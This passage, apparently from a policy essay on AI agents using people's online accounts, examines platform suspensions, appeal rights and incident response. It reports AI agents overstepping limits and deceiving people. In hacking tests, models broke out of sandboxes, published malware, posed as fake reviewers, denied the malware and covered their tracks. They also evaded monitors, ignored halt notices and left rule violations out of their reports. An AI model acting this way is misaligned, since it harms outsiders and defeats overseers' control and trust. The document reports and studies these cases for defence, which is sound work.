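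Zhang and Xu prefer what they call certified delegation. An agent that meets a verifiable standard for authorisation, auditing, request rates, data use and security gets protected access, and the platform may not refuse it merely for being automated. The platform can still exclude any other agent. If access were an unconditional right, an agent company would spend too little on safety, because it doesn't bear all the harm when its agent overloads a site or leaks a stranger's messages. In their simulations, certified delegation wastes less value than either extreme, but the simulations use illustrative settings and do not estimate any real dispute.

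The preferred regime also depends on the setting. Users have the better claim where most of the value comes from the agent's skill and the user's own effort, while platforms have the better claim where identity, privacy or harm to others matters most. This is sensible, but it leaves much of the dispute to the certifier, who must decide how safe an agent has to be. Too strict a standard could exclude small developers as effectively as a platform's veto, but other people would be exposed to harm if the standard were too lax.

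The bargaining assumption is also optimistic. In a model that divides the gains by Shapley value, the parties always reach a deal, and the loss comes from investing too little beforehand. Amazon and Meta did not reach a deal, and the shoppers lost access. A platform's veto could therefore do more harm than the model implies. However, a platform funded by advertising may lose more from agents than it could recover by bargaining, in which case its refusal is not just a tactic for getting a better price.

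### The banks' restrictions

Banks have the strongest case for refusing these agents. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, relaying an Axios report, said on 23 October 2026 that large US banks had detected agents in customer accounts, some of them attempting transactions. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among those blocking agents and changing their terms. The banks said they struggled to tell customers from unauthorised bots. Their rules generally require customers to keep control of their accounts and not share their logins. Executives also feared that an agent with a valid login might spend or move money without its owner's instructions.

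Security is a more convincing reason to block agents at a bank than at a shop. A shopper can return the wrong item, but money transferred to a fraudster may be gone within minutes. Automated visits can also add load to a bank's systems and weaken the signals it uses to detect theft.

Liability is harder to determine. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, a bank must generally refund all but a limited amount of a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. It does not have to refund transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised.

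Suppose a customer gives an agent the password and asks it to pay the electricity bill, and the agent sends $2,000 to the wrong company. The bank could argue that the customer supplied the password and must bear the loss. The customer could answer that an agent is not a "person" and had no permission for that payment. If a court extended the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to banking, it might hurt the customer's case, because a transfer made with a tool looks like the customer's own. Either way, the dispute would probably be expensive for the bank, which has no contract with the agent's maker that would let it recover its costs.

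Federal law also gives customers some support. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform, requires banks to give consumers their own account data in electronic form. The Act's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress was thinking of people and companies with legal authority. A program hardly fits the definition, though the company that runs it might.

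The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued detailed rules under this section in October 2024. They would have required banks to share data with authorised third parties through a separate interface, without the customer's password. A banking group and a Kentucky bank sued. The bureau decided in 2025 to rewrite the rules, and that October a federal court in Kentucky stopped it from enforcing them in the meantime. The right remained in the statute, but without enforceable rules on who could use it and how.

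Even the 2024 rules covered only data. They gave no one a right to have a program operate an account and move money, which is what worries the banks most. Under both these rules and Zhang and Xu's criteria, a bank has a strong case for blocking an agent from making transfers. It has a weaker case for refusing an agent that only reads last month's transactions, provided the agent can do so without the password. If the bank offers no way to do that, the customer must either share the login or do without the agent.

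### Appeals in the European Union

Most people whose agents get them suspended will never sue. They need to know what they did wrong and to have someone competent review the case. The EU's Digital Services Act gives them a right to both, at least on some services.

| Article | Who must comply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Companies that store users' content, whatever their size | Reasons: the facts, the rule the user broke, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision |
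| 20 | Online platforms, except small firms | At least six months to complain, free of charge, and a decision that is not solely automated |
| 21 | Online platforms, except small firms | Review by a certified outside body, normally within 90 days |

Under Article 20, suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints. Software may sort complaints and suggest answers, but it cannot decide alone. If a complaint shows that a suspension was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

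The outside bodies under Article 21 cannot issue decisions that bind the platform, although both sides must take part in good faith. A user pays little or nothing, and if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The share of all suspensions that are wrong may be different, because people with a good case are more likely to persist and the figure also covers removed posts. A ruling for the user does not guarantee that the platform complied.

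These rights may not cover every suspension over an agent. All three articles apply when a platform acts because the user's "information" is illegal or breaks its terms. A ban for AI-written spam clearly qualifies, although Article 17 exempts deceptive bulk advertising from the duty to give reasons. It is less clear whether locking an account over a suspected hijacking qualifies, because the platform is reacting to the login and may have no objection to anything the user posted. The same doubt applies when users are suspended for using the wrong software, as the OpenClaw users were.

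Email is another gap, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads content to the public, and its preamble excludes email and private messaging. A Facebook user in Spain can therefore challenge a ban before an outside body, but a Gmail user there probably can't, even though the mailbox may control access to a dozen other accounts.

### Appeals in the United States

The US has no general federal law that requires a platform to explain a suspension or hear an appeal. A user can sue for breach of contract, but the platform wrote the contract and usually reserved broad powers to suspend. Courts have rejected many lawsuits over closed accounts under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over what users post and what the services remove. Platforms also have a First Amendment right to choose which speech they carry.

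Texas passed a law in 2021 that requires the largest social networks to explain removals and offer an appeal. In 2024, the Supreme Court sent a challenge to the law back to the lower courts without settling it. Elsewhere, users mostly depend on whatever appeal the company chooses to offer.

### Appeals at Meta

A right to appeal does not guarantee a useful answer. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a July New York Times investigation into such cases. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for a further review.

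Because the couple work from Portugal, the EU rules should have covered them. Meta could end its own process, but it couldn't stop them from going to an outside body. Article 20 requires a platform to tell users about that option when it decides a complaint. The lines Constantin quotes from Meta's reply don't include this information, though the rest of the message might have. Constantin describes the appeal as automated, which also fell short of the Act if no qualified person supervised it.

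Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened. Noah got his Google account back after his post reached millions of people, and the owner of the pages that Muse had been using recovered them after a senator's office took up his case. People without a large audience or a politician's help are probably under-represented in all these reports, and their appeals may go worse.

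Meta announced in March that AI would handle more account decisions and appeals. It later laid off thousands of employees, including some who did this work. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review. Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts replied that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times raised.

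Software may well make fewer mistakes than human moderators, who also get things wrong, but many mistakes can remain. If human staff would have wrongly banned 1,000 people, a 13% reduction still leaves 870 who need an appeal that works. A lower error rate in the first decision also doesn't mean that the appeal catches the errors. If similar software handles both stages, it may make the same mistake about an account twice.

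None of the people in Constantin's article is known to have used an agent. An appeal is even harder for someone who did. A wrongly accused teacher can point to her lessons, but a user whose agent logged in at 3 a.m. has to show that they authorised it, and few appeal forms have a place for that evidence.

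## Do platform checks stop an agent that is doing harm?

Mistaken suspensions would be easier to accept if the same checks reliably stopped agents that do harm. Several incidents in 2026 accidentally tested whether they do. AI companies and a British government institute were measuring how well models can hack, and some of the agents ended up acting on the real internet, where they encountered the usual defences of email providers, a software registry and GitHub.

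Platform defences can make an agent give up (deterrence), slow it down before it eventually gets through (delay), or limit the damage once harm has begun (containment). Providers mostly use sign-up checks for deterrence, and takedowns and suspensions for containment.

### A malicious package on PyPI

Programmers install most Python software from PyPI, a public registry where anyone with an account can upload packages. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published malware there during a test of its hacking skills.

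Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model found setup instructions for the company's staff that included installing a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it.

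The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it needed a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a free number, then tried and failed to get money to pay for one. It eventually got past the sign-up checks and registered. Anthropic numbered the model's 1,881 actions in a later assessment, which gives a rough idea of how much work this took.

| Actions | What the model was doing |
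|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet |
| 60 to 69 | Decided to publish a malicious package |
| 85 to 300 | Tried many email providers |
| 300 to 560 | Looked for a phone number and, briefly, for money |
| 1,395 to 1,450 | Published the package, which outside systems installed |
| 1,456 to 1,560 | Collected credentials and used them against a real company |
| 1,685 to 1,881 | Worked on a second malicious package |

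The model spent about a quarter of the session looking for an email address and a phone number, and about 70% of the session passed between its decision and the package's publication. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so if the model worked at a steady pace, it needed between 7 and 24 hours to carry out its plan. Sign-up checks may not account for all of that time, but Anthropic says the model spent most of the session trying to upload the package.

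PyPI's security systems then removed the package automatically, after it had been online for about an hour by Anthropic's account. By then 15 systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. That was lucky, because these companies are better prepared than most to run suspicious code. Even so, one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

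Removing the package prevented further installations, but it did not cancel the stolen credentials or stop the model. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

### False identities on GitHub

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do before the public gets them. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking challenge, with 122 runs in total, and deliberately let them use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. All of this happened between 25 and 28 July.

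In the most serious run, Mythos 5 seems to have mistaken a real open-source project on GitHub for part of the challenge. It got past GitHub's sign-up checks, opened accounts under invented identities, and submitted malicious code to the project disguised as a bug fix. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who approved of the change. It also emailed the project's maintainers under false names.

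People on GitHub grew suspicious, and one user tested the agent's posted code in an isolated container. The agent briefly gained full control of the container and watched for GitHub credentials but got none, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. A user publicly warned that the bug fix contained malware. The agent denied it, and its second account backed up the denial. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent then swapped in a new version of the malicious code while claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake. A human maintainer rejected the change.

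GitHub's own role is less clear. AISI credits the maintainer, a member of the public and its own security monitoring. Neither AISI nor Willison, who summarised the technical report, mentions an alarm from GitHub. After AISI contacted it, GitHub confirmed that the agent had broken its terms, then helped to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the affected users. Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* adds that GitHub suspended the account the agent had created. It is unclear whether GitHub did so before AISI contacted it.

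At least some of the agents' accounts stayed open for a while. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. Chaos Labs reports that in one run, Mythos 5 created 145 repositories (project folders) and 33 software releases. Few new users produce that much, and volume is one of the easier signals for a platform to check. GitHub may have noticed and chosen to wait, or told nobody, but there is no public evidence of either.

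One of GitHub's defences did help indirectly. The agent got past some of GitHub's network restrictions, and the resulting traffic set off an alert at AISI on the morning of 28 July. AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI was fortunate to get the alert, because its monitoring was designed for general security and not for watching the test. By then, the agents had already been misbehaving for up to three days.

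### Stolen credentials at Hugging Face

Sign-up checks don't stop an agent that enters with someone else's credentials. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that installed software for them. They then used further flaws and stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents were looking for the answers to the challenges.

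Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports about 17,600 actions in total, most of them within a single day. The first was on 9 July at 02:28 UTC and the last on 13 July at 14:14, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access.

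Hugging Face, the victim, both noticed the attack and ended it. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It found that the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services, but it found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It knew by then that an autonomous agent system was responsible. Outsiders learned whose system it was only on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that the models were its own, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026).

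One set of anti-abuse checks hindered the response to the attack. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's own account, reported that the company first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safety guardrails blocked much of the work, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The attacking agents had no such guardrails. Analysing an attack involves much of the same code and many of the same questions as carrying one out, so the guardrails had trouble telling investigators from attackers, much as a login system may be unable to tell a user's agent from a thief.

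Attackers also used stolen credentials to bypass PyPI's sign-up checks in an earlier case, in which no AI agent is known to have been involved. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how they put malware into new releases of two popular packages, litellm and telnyx, after an upload credential leaked. They did not have to register anything, and they reached people who already trusted the packages.

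### How far do the test conditions limit the lesson?

All the agents in these tests had instructions to hack something and ran without some of the protections in the public versions.

| | Anthropic's test (PyPI) | AISI's test (GitHub) | OpenAI's test (Hugging Face) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Closed, but the agents broke out |
| Safeguards | Misuse filters and monitoring off; safety training still in place | Misuse filters off | Usual guardrails off |
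| Other pressure on the agent | Prompt said there was no internet and set no limits on where to search | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | The agents were trying to cheat on the challenges |

The incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent that reads mail or runs a shop would attack someone. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

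The test conditions matter less for judging the platforms. The email providers, PyPI and GitHub did not know about the test and presumably ran their usual checks. They faced a capable, persistent agent with its filters switched off, roughly what they would face from a criminal who had obtained such a model.

A more serious limitation is that the reports cover only agents that got past the checks. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs for cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A run in which a phone requirement made the model give up would not have qualified. The incidents therefore show that sign-up checks sometimes fail, but not how often they succeed.

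### Do checks deter agents?

The best evidence comes from a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to its own incident. The researchers tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises. Each model began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers watched whether it would attack an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. Another AI model generated the replies from websites and other services, so nothing reached the real internet.

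| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
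| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Sign-up checks are one practical barrier, and they can make even a very determined model give up, at least for a time. In one run, Mythos 5 dropped its plan after concluding that its email route was "fully dead" and its route to a GitHub account was "captcha-dead".

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mainly because it expected to fail. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models like this might attack more often where it is easier. They also think barriers may partly explain why more capable models attacked more, as with the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra. If they are right, a sign-up check that works today will work less well on next year's models, unless those models are also more reluctant to attack.

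The simulation probably makes sign-up checks look stronger than they are. A simulated CAPTCHA blocks an agent whenever the model running the simulation generates that outcome, but outside the simulation, Mythos 5 got accounts on both PyPI and GitHub. The low figures for the newest Anthropic models are also uncertain, because these models suspected an alignment test much more often. GPT-6 Astra described its results as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so it might act differently on a real network.

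#### Can a check make an agent think again?

An agent can also infer from a check that it is dealing with real people. When Mythos 5 ran into the bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it noted that this "smells like the REAL internet". At its next action, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then talked itself out of this concern and continued.

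Anthropic later replayed the session from various points, changing what the model had seen. Subtle clues, such as genuine security certificates, made the model more likely to say that the internet might be real but hardly affected what it did. But when the network output included an explicit statement that the model had reached a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

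Reminders about the limits of the task wore off quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

These results suggest that a platform might deter some agents with little effort by stating on its sign-up and upload pages that the service is live and that real people will be affected. Nobody seems to have tried this. The message would probably have to appear at upload, since an agent could take hundreds of actions between signing up and uploading. A website's text also carries less authority than the reminders in Anthropic's replays, which came from the model's user. And an operator who wants to do harm can tell the agent to ignore such notices.

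Even strong warnings sometimes fail to stop an agent. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the GitHub attack with 16 notes added to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, each indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. The model continued the attack in every replay, although when questioned separately it usually said that continuing would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

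### What is a delay worth?

The PyPI case is good evidence that sign-up checks can delay an agent, probably by several hours. The delay achieved little because nobody used the time to intervene. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. On 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, it began the review that uncovered this incident. Someone watching the run would have been warned hundreds of actions in advance, since a model that is supposed to be solving a puzzle offline has no good reason to look for a phone number and cryptocurrency.

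Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated, and that monitor's assessment relied on this claim.

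Delay also helps when an agent can take only a limited number of actions. Mythos 5 had fewer than 500 actions left when it published its package, and it ran out before it could publish the second one. If registration had taken five minutes, it could have spent the rest of the session on attacks. But this benefit depends on the operator's limit, and an operator who means harm can start another session.

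Agents can also skip the sign-up checks by reusing an earlier agent's accounts, as some did on GitHub. A provider that checks only at registration delays just the first agent to use an account. To delay later ones, it would have to close the account or check again.

### Containing the damage

Whether agents were contained depended mostly on who was monitoring them. Containment was weakest on DseWiki, a little-known German-language programming wiki that OpenAI agents used for about six weeks to share answers and ways of evading controls. TechSpot, relaying a Reuters report, says outside researchers discovered this months later and reconstructed some 18,000 posts.

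| Platform | Who noticed | What ended the activity | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | PyPI's automated systems | PyPI removed the package, though the model went on until its session timed out | The package was online for about an hour |
| GitHub | A user and a maintainer, and separately AISI | AISI shut down the runs | 25 to 28 July, across all runs |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its security team cut network access | Four and a half days |
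| DseWiki | Outside researchers, months later | Unclear | About six weeks |

PyPI acted by far the fastest, and without waiting for a complaint. It removed the package because it was harmful, and presumably would have done the same if a person had uploaded it. Scanning for malware has a large advantage over trying to detect agents, because an honest programmer whose agent uploads a harmless package has little to fear from a scan. Scans can still make mistakes, but there is no reason to expect more of them for people who use agents.

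An hour was still too slow to prevent the worst of the damage, because automatic scanners had already installed the package. PyPI could do better by scanning packages before releasing them, but every honest programmer would then have to wait. Even fast enforcement cannot undo some kinds of harm. For example, an email provider that suspends an agent's mailbox cannot take back messages the agent has already sent, such as those Mythos 5 wrote to the GitHub project's maintainers.

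On GitHub, maintainers stopped the malicious code, rather than automated checks like PyPI's. A maintainer has to approve an outsider's change before it becomes part of a project, so the agent could not spread the code just by having an account. This safeguard depends on the maintainer's attention, and the agent had invented a reviewer to reassure them. A tired volunteer with many changes to review might have approved this one. AISI calls the margin between failure and success narrow in several cases.

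Ordinary companies did worse at detecting intrusions. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July affected three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed anything. Either these companies had no equivalent of PyPI's scanners or Hugging Face's security team, or their defences missed the intrusion.

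Even when a platform contains an agent well, it can do so only on its own service. After PyPI removed a package, Mythos 5 started on another. The agents on GitHub stopped permanently when AISI, which was running them, switched them off.

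## Does a suspension help or hinder the people responsible for an agent?

A suspension stops whatever the agent was doing in that account. The people responsible still have to stop the agent itself, find out what it did, tell the people it harmed and get back to normal. Security staff call this incident response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST, divides it into detection, response and recovery. Response includes containing the harm, preserving evidence and notifying people. The guidance defines incidents to include breaches of acceptable-use policies, such as an agent spamming strangers from its owner's mailbox.

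NIST wrote for organisations with security staff, whereas someone who runs an agent on a personal Gmail account has to do everything alone. There is also little direct evidence on how suspensions affect this work. The public incident reports don't compare similar cases with and without a suspension. Much of the argument therefore rests on providers' written rules and inferences from them.

In a hypothetical case, Maria runs a small shop from a free Gmail address. Her agent answers customers through an OAuth token, and it also has logins for the shop's order system and a text-messaging service. At 02:00, it misreads a report and starts telling customers that their last payment failed and they must pay again. It sends ten messages a minute. Google disables the account at 02:20, after 200 messages, and Maria wakes at 07:00. The suspension spares up to 300 customers, because the agent would otherwise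 have reached free Gmail's reported limit of 500 messages a day at 02:50.

### Detection

Google is better placed than Maria to notice the problem. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider may detect malicious activity sooner than any one customer because it can compare events across all of them. It may also be able to use what it learns from one customer's incident to protect the others. If a faulty update caused the same mistake in a thousand shops' agents, Google could see a thousand similar bursts of mail.

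A suspension may be the operator's first sign that something is wrong, but it is not a reliable one. Google sends an email or text about a disabled account only "in some cases"; otherwise, the account holder sees the explanation when they try to sign in. Someone whose agent handles their mail may not sign in for days. If the notice goes to a second mailbox that the agent also manages, the agent may be the only one to read it.

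An agent that receives a platform's message might not pass it on to its operator. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had a server display notices to agents as they logged in to do a routine task. When the notice told them to keep out, agents withdrew in 55% to 100% of the runs in which they received it, depending on the model, except for Llama 3.3, an open model that mostly failed to engage with the notice. When the notice was only a warning, no agent mentioned it to its operator in 100 runs. The study tested old models, such as GPT-4o, and used login notices rather than emails. Still, a provider that sends a warning before a suspension can't assume that a person will see it.

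Microsoft handles this better for organisations. According to its *Remove blocked users from the Restricted entities page*, a business user who exceeds the limits on outgoing mail gets a bounced message with advice to contact the administrator, and administrators get a separate alert by default. If the sender is an agent, a human will still find out as long as at least one administrator is a human who reads the alerts.

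Even a prompt notice can mislead the operator. If Google tells Maria it saw suspicious activity, she will probably look for a thief and change her password while the agent keeps acting on other services. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who check only the known target may underestimate an incident and let it continue on other targets. Maria should check every service the agent can reach, but a notice about one mailbox won't list them.

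### Containment

A provider can suspend an account without anyone else's cooperation, including the agent's, so it can contain an incident when nobody else is able or willing to. The operator may be asleep, as Maria is, or may be a spammer who runs the agent on purpose and doesn't want to stop it. If an agent registered the account by itself, the provider may not know who the operator is.

A suspension can help because telling an agent to change course or stop often fails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes users who tried to redirect an agent and couldn't. According to the paper, control tends to shift from correcting agents during a task to setting limits beforehand or stopping them afterwards. Munirathinam tested halt notices sent to agents in the middle of a server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini finished the job anyway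 in all 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. A separate program that shut the agent down when the notice appeared worked in all 120 runs, across six models.

Suspension is just as forceful, but it cuts off only one service and leaves the agent running. At 02:21 Maria's agent can still use the order system and the text-messaging service, so it could keep demanding payment by text. Muse kept emailing lawyers and officials after Meta disabled the pages it had been using.

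A full lockout can even make it harder to stop the agent. If Maria logs in to her agent's control panel through Sign in with Google, losing her Google account may leave her unable to turn the agent off. She could still shut down an agent that runs on her own computer. For one that runs in the cloud, she would have to persuade the company that provides it that she is the customer, without access to the email address on file.

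Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting providers contain certain incidents automatically, such as a large flood of hostile traffic. They also recommend that the organisation's own responders can still choose containment measures manually. The contract should set out each party's powers, including whether the provider may switch off a service on its own judgment. Consumer terms give the provider this power without giving the account holder a comparable choice. For example, Maria cannot arrange in advance for Google to block only her outgoing mail if her agent misbehaves.

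### What does an agent do when it is blocked?

How well a suspension contains an agent depends on whether the agent gives up or looks for another route, which is partly up to its designers. *AC4A* (2026) presents a permission system with several settings for what an agent does when it is refused access. In one, the agent asks the user for permission. In the loosest, called YOLO, a language model writes new permissions and the agent retries until it gets in. *AC4A* describes the safest arrangement as one where the user sets permissions by hand and the agent either asks or skips the step.

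Many agents keep working on a task they can't complete unless something stops them. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs that required outside help, for instance because only an administrator could unlock a folder. Each run had a budget of 80 steps. The agents typically had enough evidence by the seventh or eighth step to know that they were stuck, but they then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs used the whole budget. In nearly 4% of runs, the agent tried something improper, such as guessing an administrator's password, reading protected credentials or disabling a test, always after it had evidence that it needed help.

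When Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions for using it, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell sharply to 6.7%, and the share with improper requests fell sharply to 0.7%. The effect depended on the model. Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only a fifth of the runs that needed it. Another model sometimes gave up too soon and handed over faults that would have cleared on a second retry.

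An agent that uses email should likewise wait out a rate limit but report a suspension, because a person has to deal with it. Repeated attempts to log in to a suspended account can't help, and they might make it look more as if someone is trying to hijack the account.

An agent doing office work has more ways round a block. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on tasks in simulated organisations, such as a payments company and a university, while the user was away. Each agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still needed a second signature. When the rule was in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs. The rate rose to 43.6% when the software running the agent told it to see the task through and sent it back to work whenever it stopped. In a sample of 178 violations under this pressure,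 agents most often broke the rule by using an emergency option after the normal one was blocked. They often left the violation out of their final reports.

Violation rates ranged from 1% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b under pressure. Models also broke the rule less often when the user stated it in the task itself, with an average violation rate under pressure of 8.5%. Maria would therefore do better to write "if you lose access to my email, stop and text me" in the agent's instructions than in a handbook it may consult.

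An agent also needs some way to stop. According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems during a hacking test in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic now advises the outside organisations that test its models to confirm that a task is solvable, because agents often look for other ways to complete one that isn't.

None of these experiments tested what an agent does when it loses its mailbox. They took place in simulated offices, coding environments and hacking exercises, and some of the models were small or old. It is reasonable to expect some agents to switch from email to text messages after a suspension, but nobody can estimate from these studies how common that would be.

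### Evidence

An investigator needs to know what the agent did and why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends collecting the agent's activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools it used. The paper argues that public information is inadequate because it omits details such as the agent's written reasoning and browser history.

Part of this record is in Maria's mailbox, which contains the 200 messages and any incoming mail that may have prompted them. The incoming mail matters if someone planted hidden instructions for the agent in an email. The agent's reasoning should be in its own logs, either on her computer or with the company that runs it. The lockout hurts her most if she has no such logs or stores them in the same Google account.

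A freeze can also protect evidence, because an agent or a thief with access to the mailbox could delete messages. The UK's AISI reports that in its test, the agent that posted malicious code on GitHub edited its earlier activity to look harmless once people challenged it. Freezing the account before then would have preserved the original. Removing malicious material too quickly destroys evidence unless the provider keeps a copy.

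What the account holder can still see and receive depends on the restriction.

| Restriction | Access to existing mail | New mail |
|---|---|---|
| Google disables a personal account | Perhaps a download of some data; none for certain violations | No stated rule |
| A Workspace administrator suspends a user | None for the user; data stays in place, and some can move to another owner | Blocked |
| Google suspends a Workspace user | None for the user | May still arrive, depending on the reason |
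| Gmail sending limit | Full access | Arrives |
| Gmail receiving limit | No stated restriction | Blocked, and no later recovery |
| Microsoft 365 sending block | No stated restriction | Arrives |

The Workspace rules come from Google's *Suspend a user temporarily*, and those for personal accounts come from its page on disabled accounts. Google has listed exceptions to data downloads since August 2021. One is for account hijacking, but Google doesn't say whether it covers only accounts used to hijack others or also the hijacked accounts. It's therefore unclear whether people can download their data if Google mistook their agent for a hijacker.

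Judging by its notice to Noah, Google would probably keep Maria's data for months. But she couldn't read it on the first morning, when she would need it to work out which customers got the message.

The law does not yet fill this gap. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of security incidents involving agents that draws on 23 experts, notes that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. However, the requirement covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which an agent answering a shop's mail probably isn't, and the EU has postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also doesn't specify what to log about an agent's tool calls or changes to its memory.

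A company that deletes its logs after six months may lose evidence it later needs. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, after checking a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious. The search also shows how useful an operator's own records can be after a provider has closed an account or removed a file.

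### Notification

By 07:00 some of the 200 customers have replied to Maria, and a few who have paid twice want their money back. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations give outsiders a way to report possible incidents and take those reports seriously. Outsiders usually report problems to a one-person business by replying to its messages.

A suspension may stop customers' replies from reaching Maria. If the replies bounce, the customers at least learn that nobody has read them. If Google accepts them into a mailbox that Maria can't open, the customers will think she is ignoring them. In the worst case, the mail is lost for good. This happens when a Gmail account exceeds its limit on incoming messages, because Google cannot recover messages sent to the account during the resulting restriction, which typically lasts about a day. An agent that sends a bad message to thousands of people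 could conceivably draw enough replies to reach this limit even without a suspension.

Maria also has to warn the customers who haven't replied. Without the mailbox she may not know who they are, although the order system should have their addresses. She can write from a new address, but an unfamiliar sender telling people to ignore the shop's payment demand may look like a fraudster. Google could warn the recipients itself, but Maria can't require it to. GitHub did something similar when it worked with AISI to notify users whom the institute's agent had contacted.

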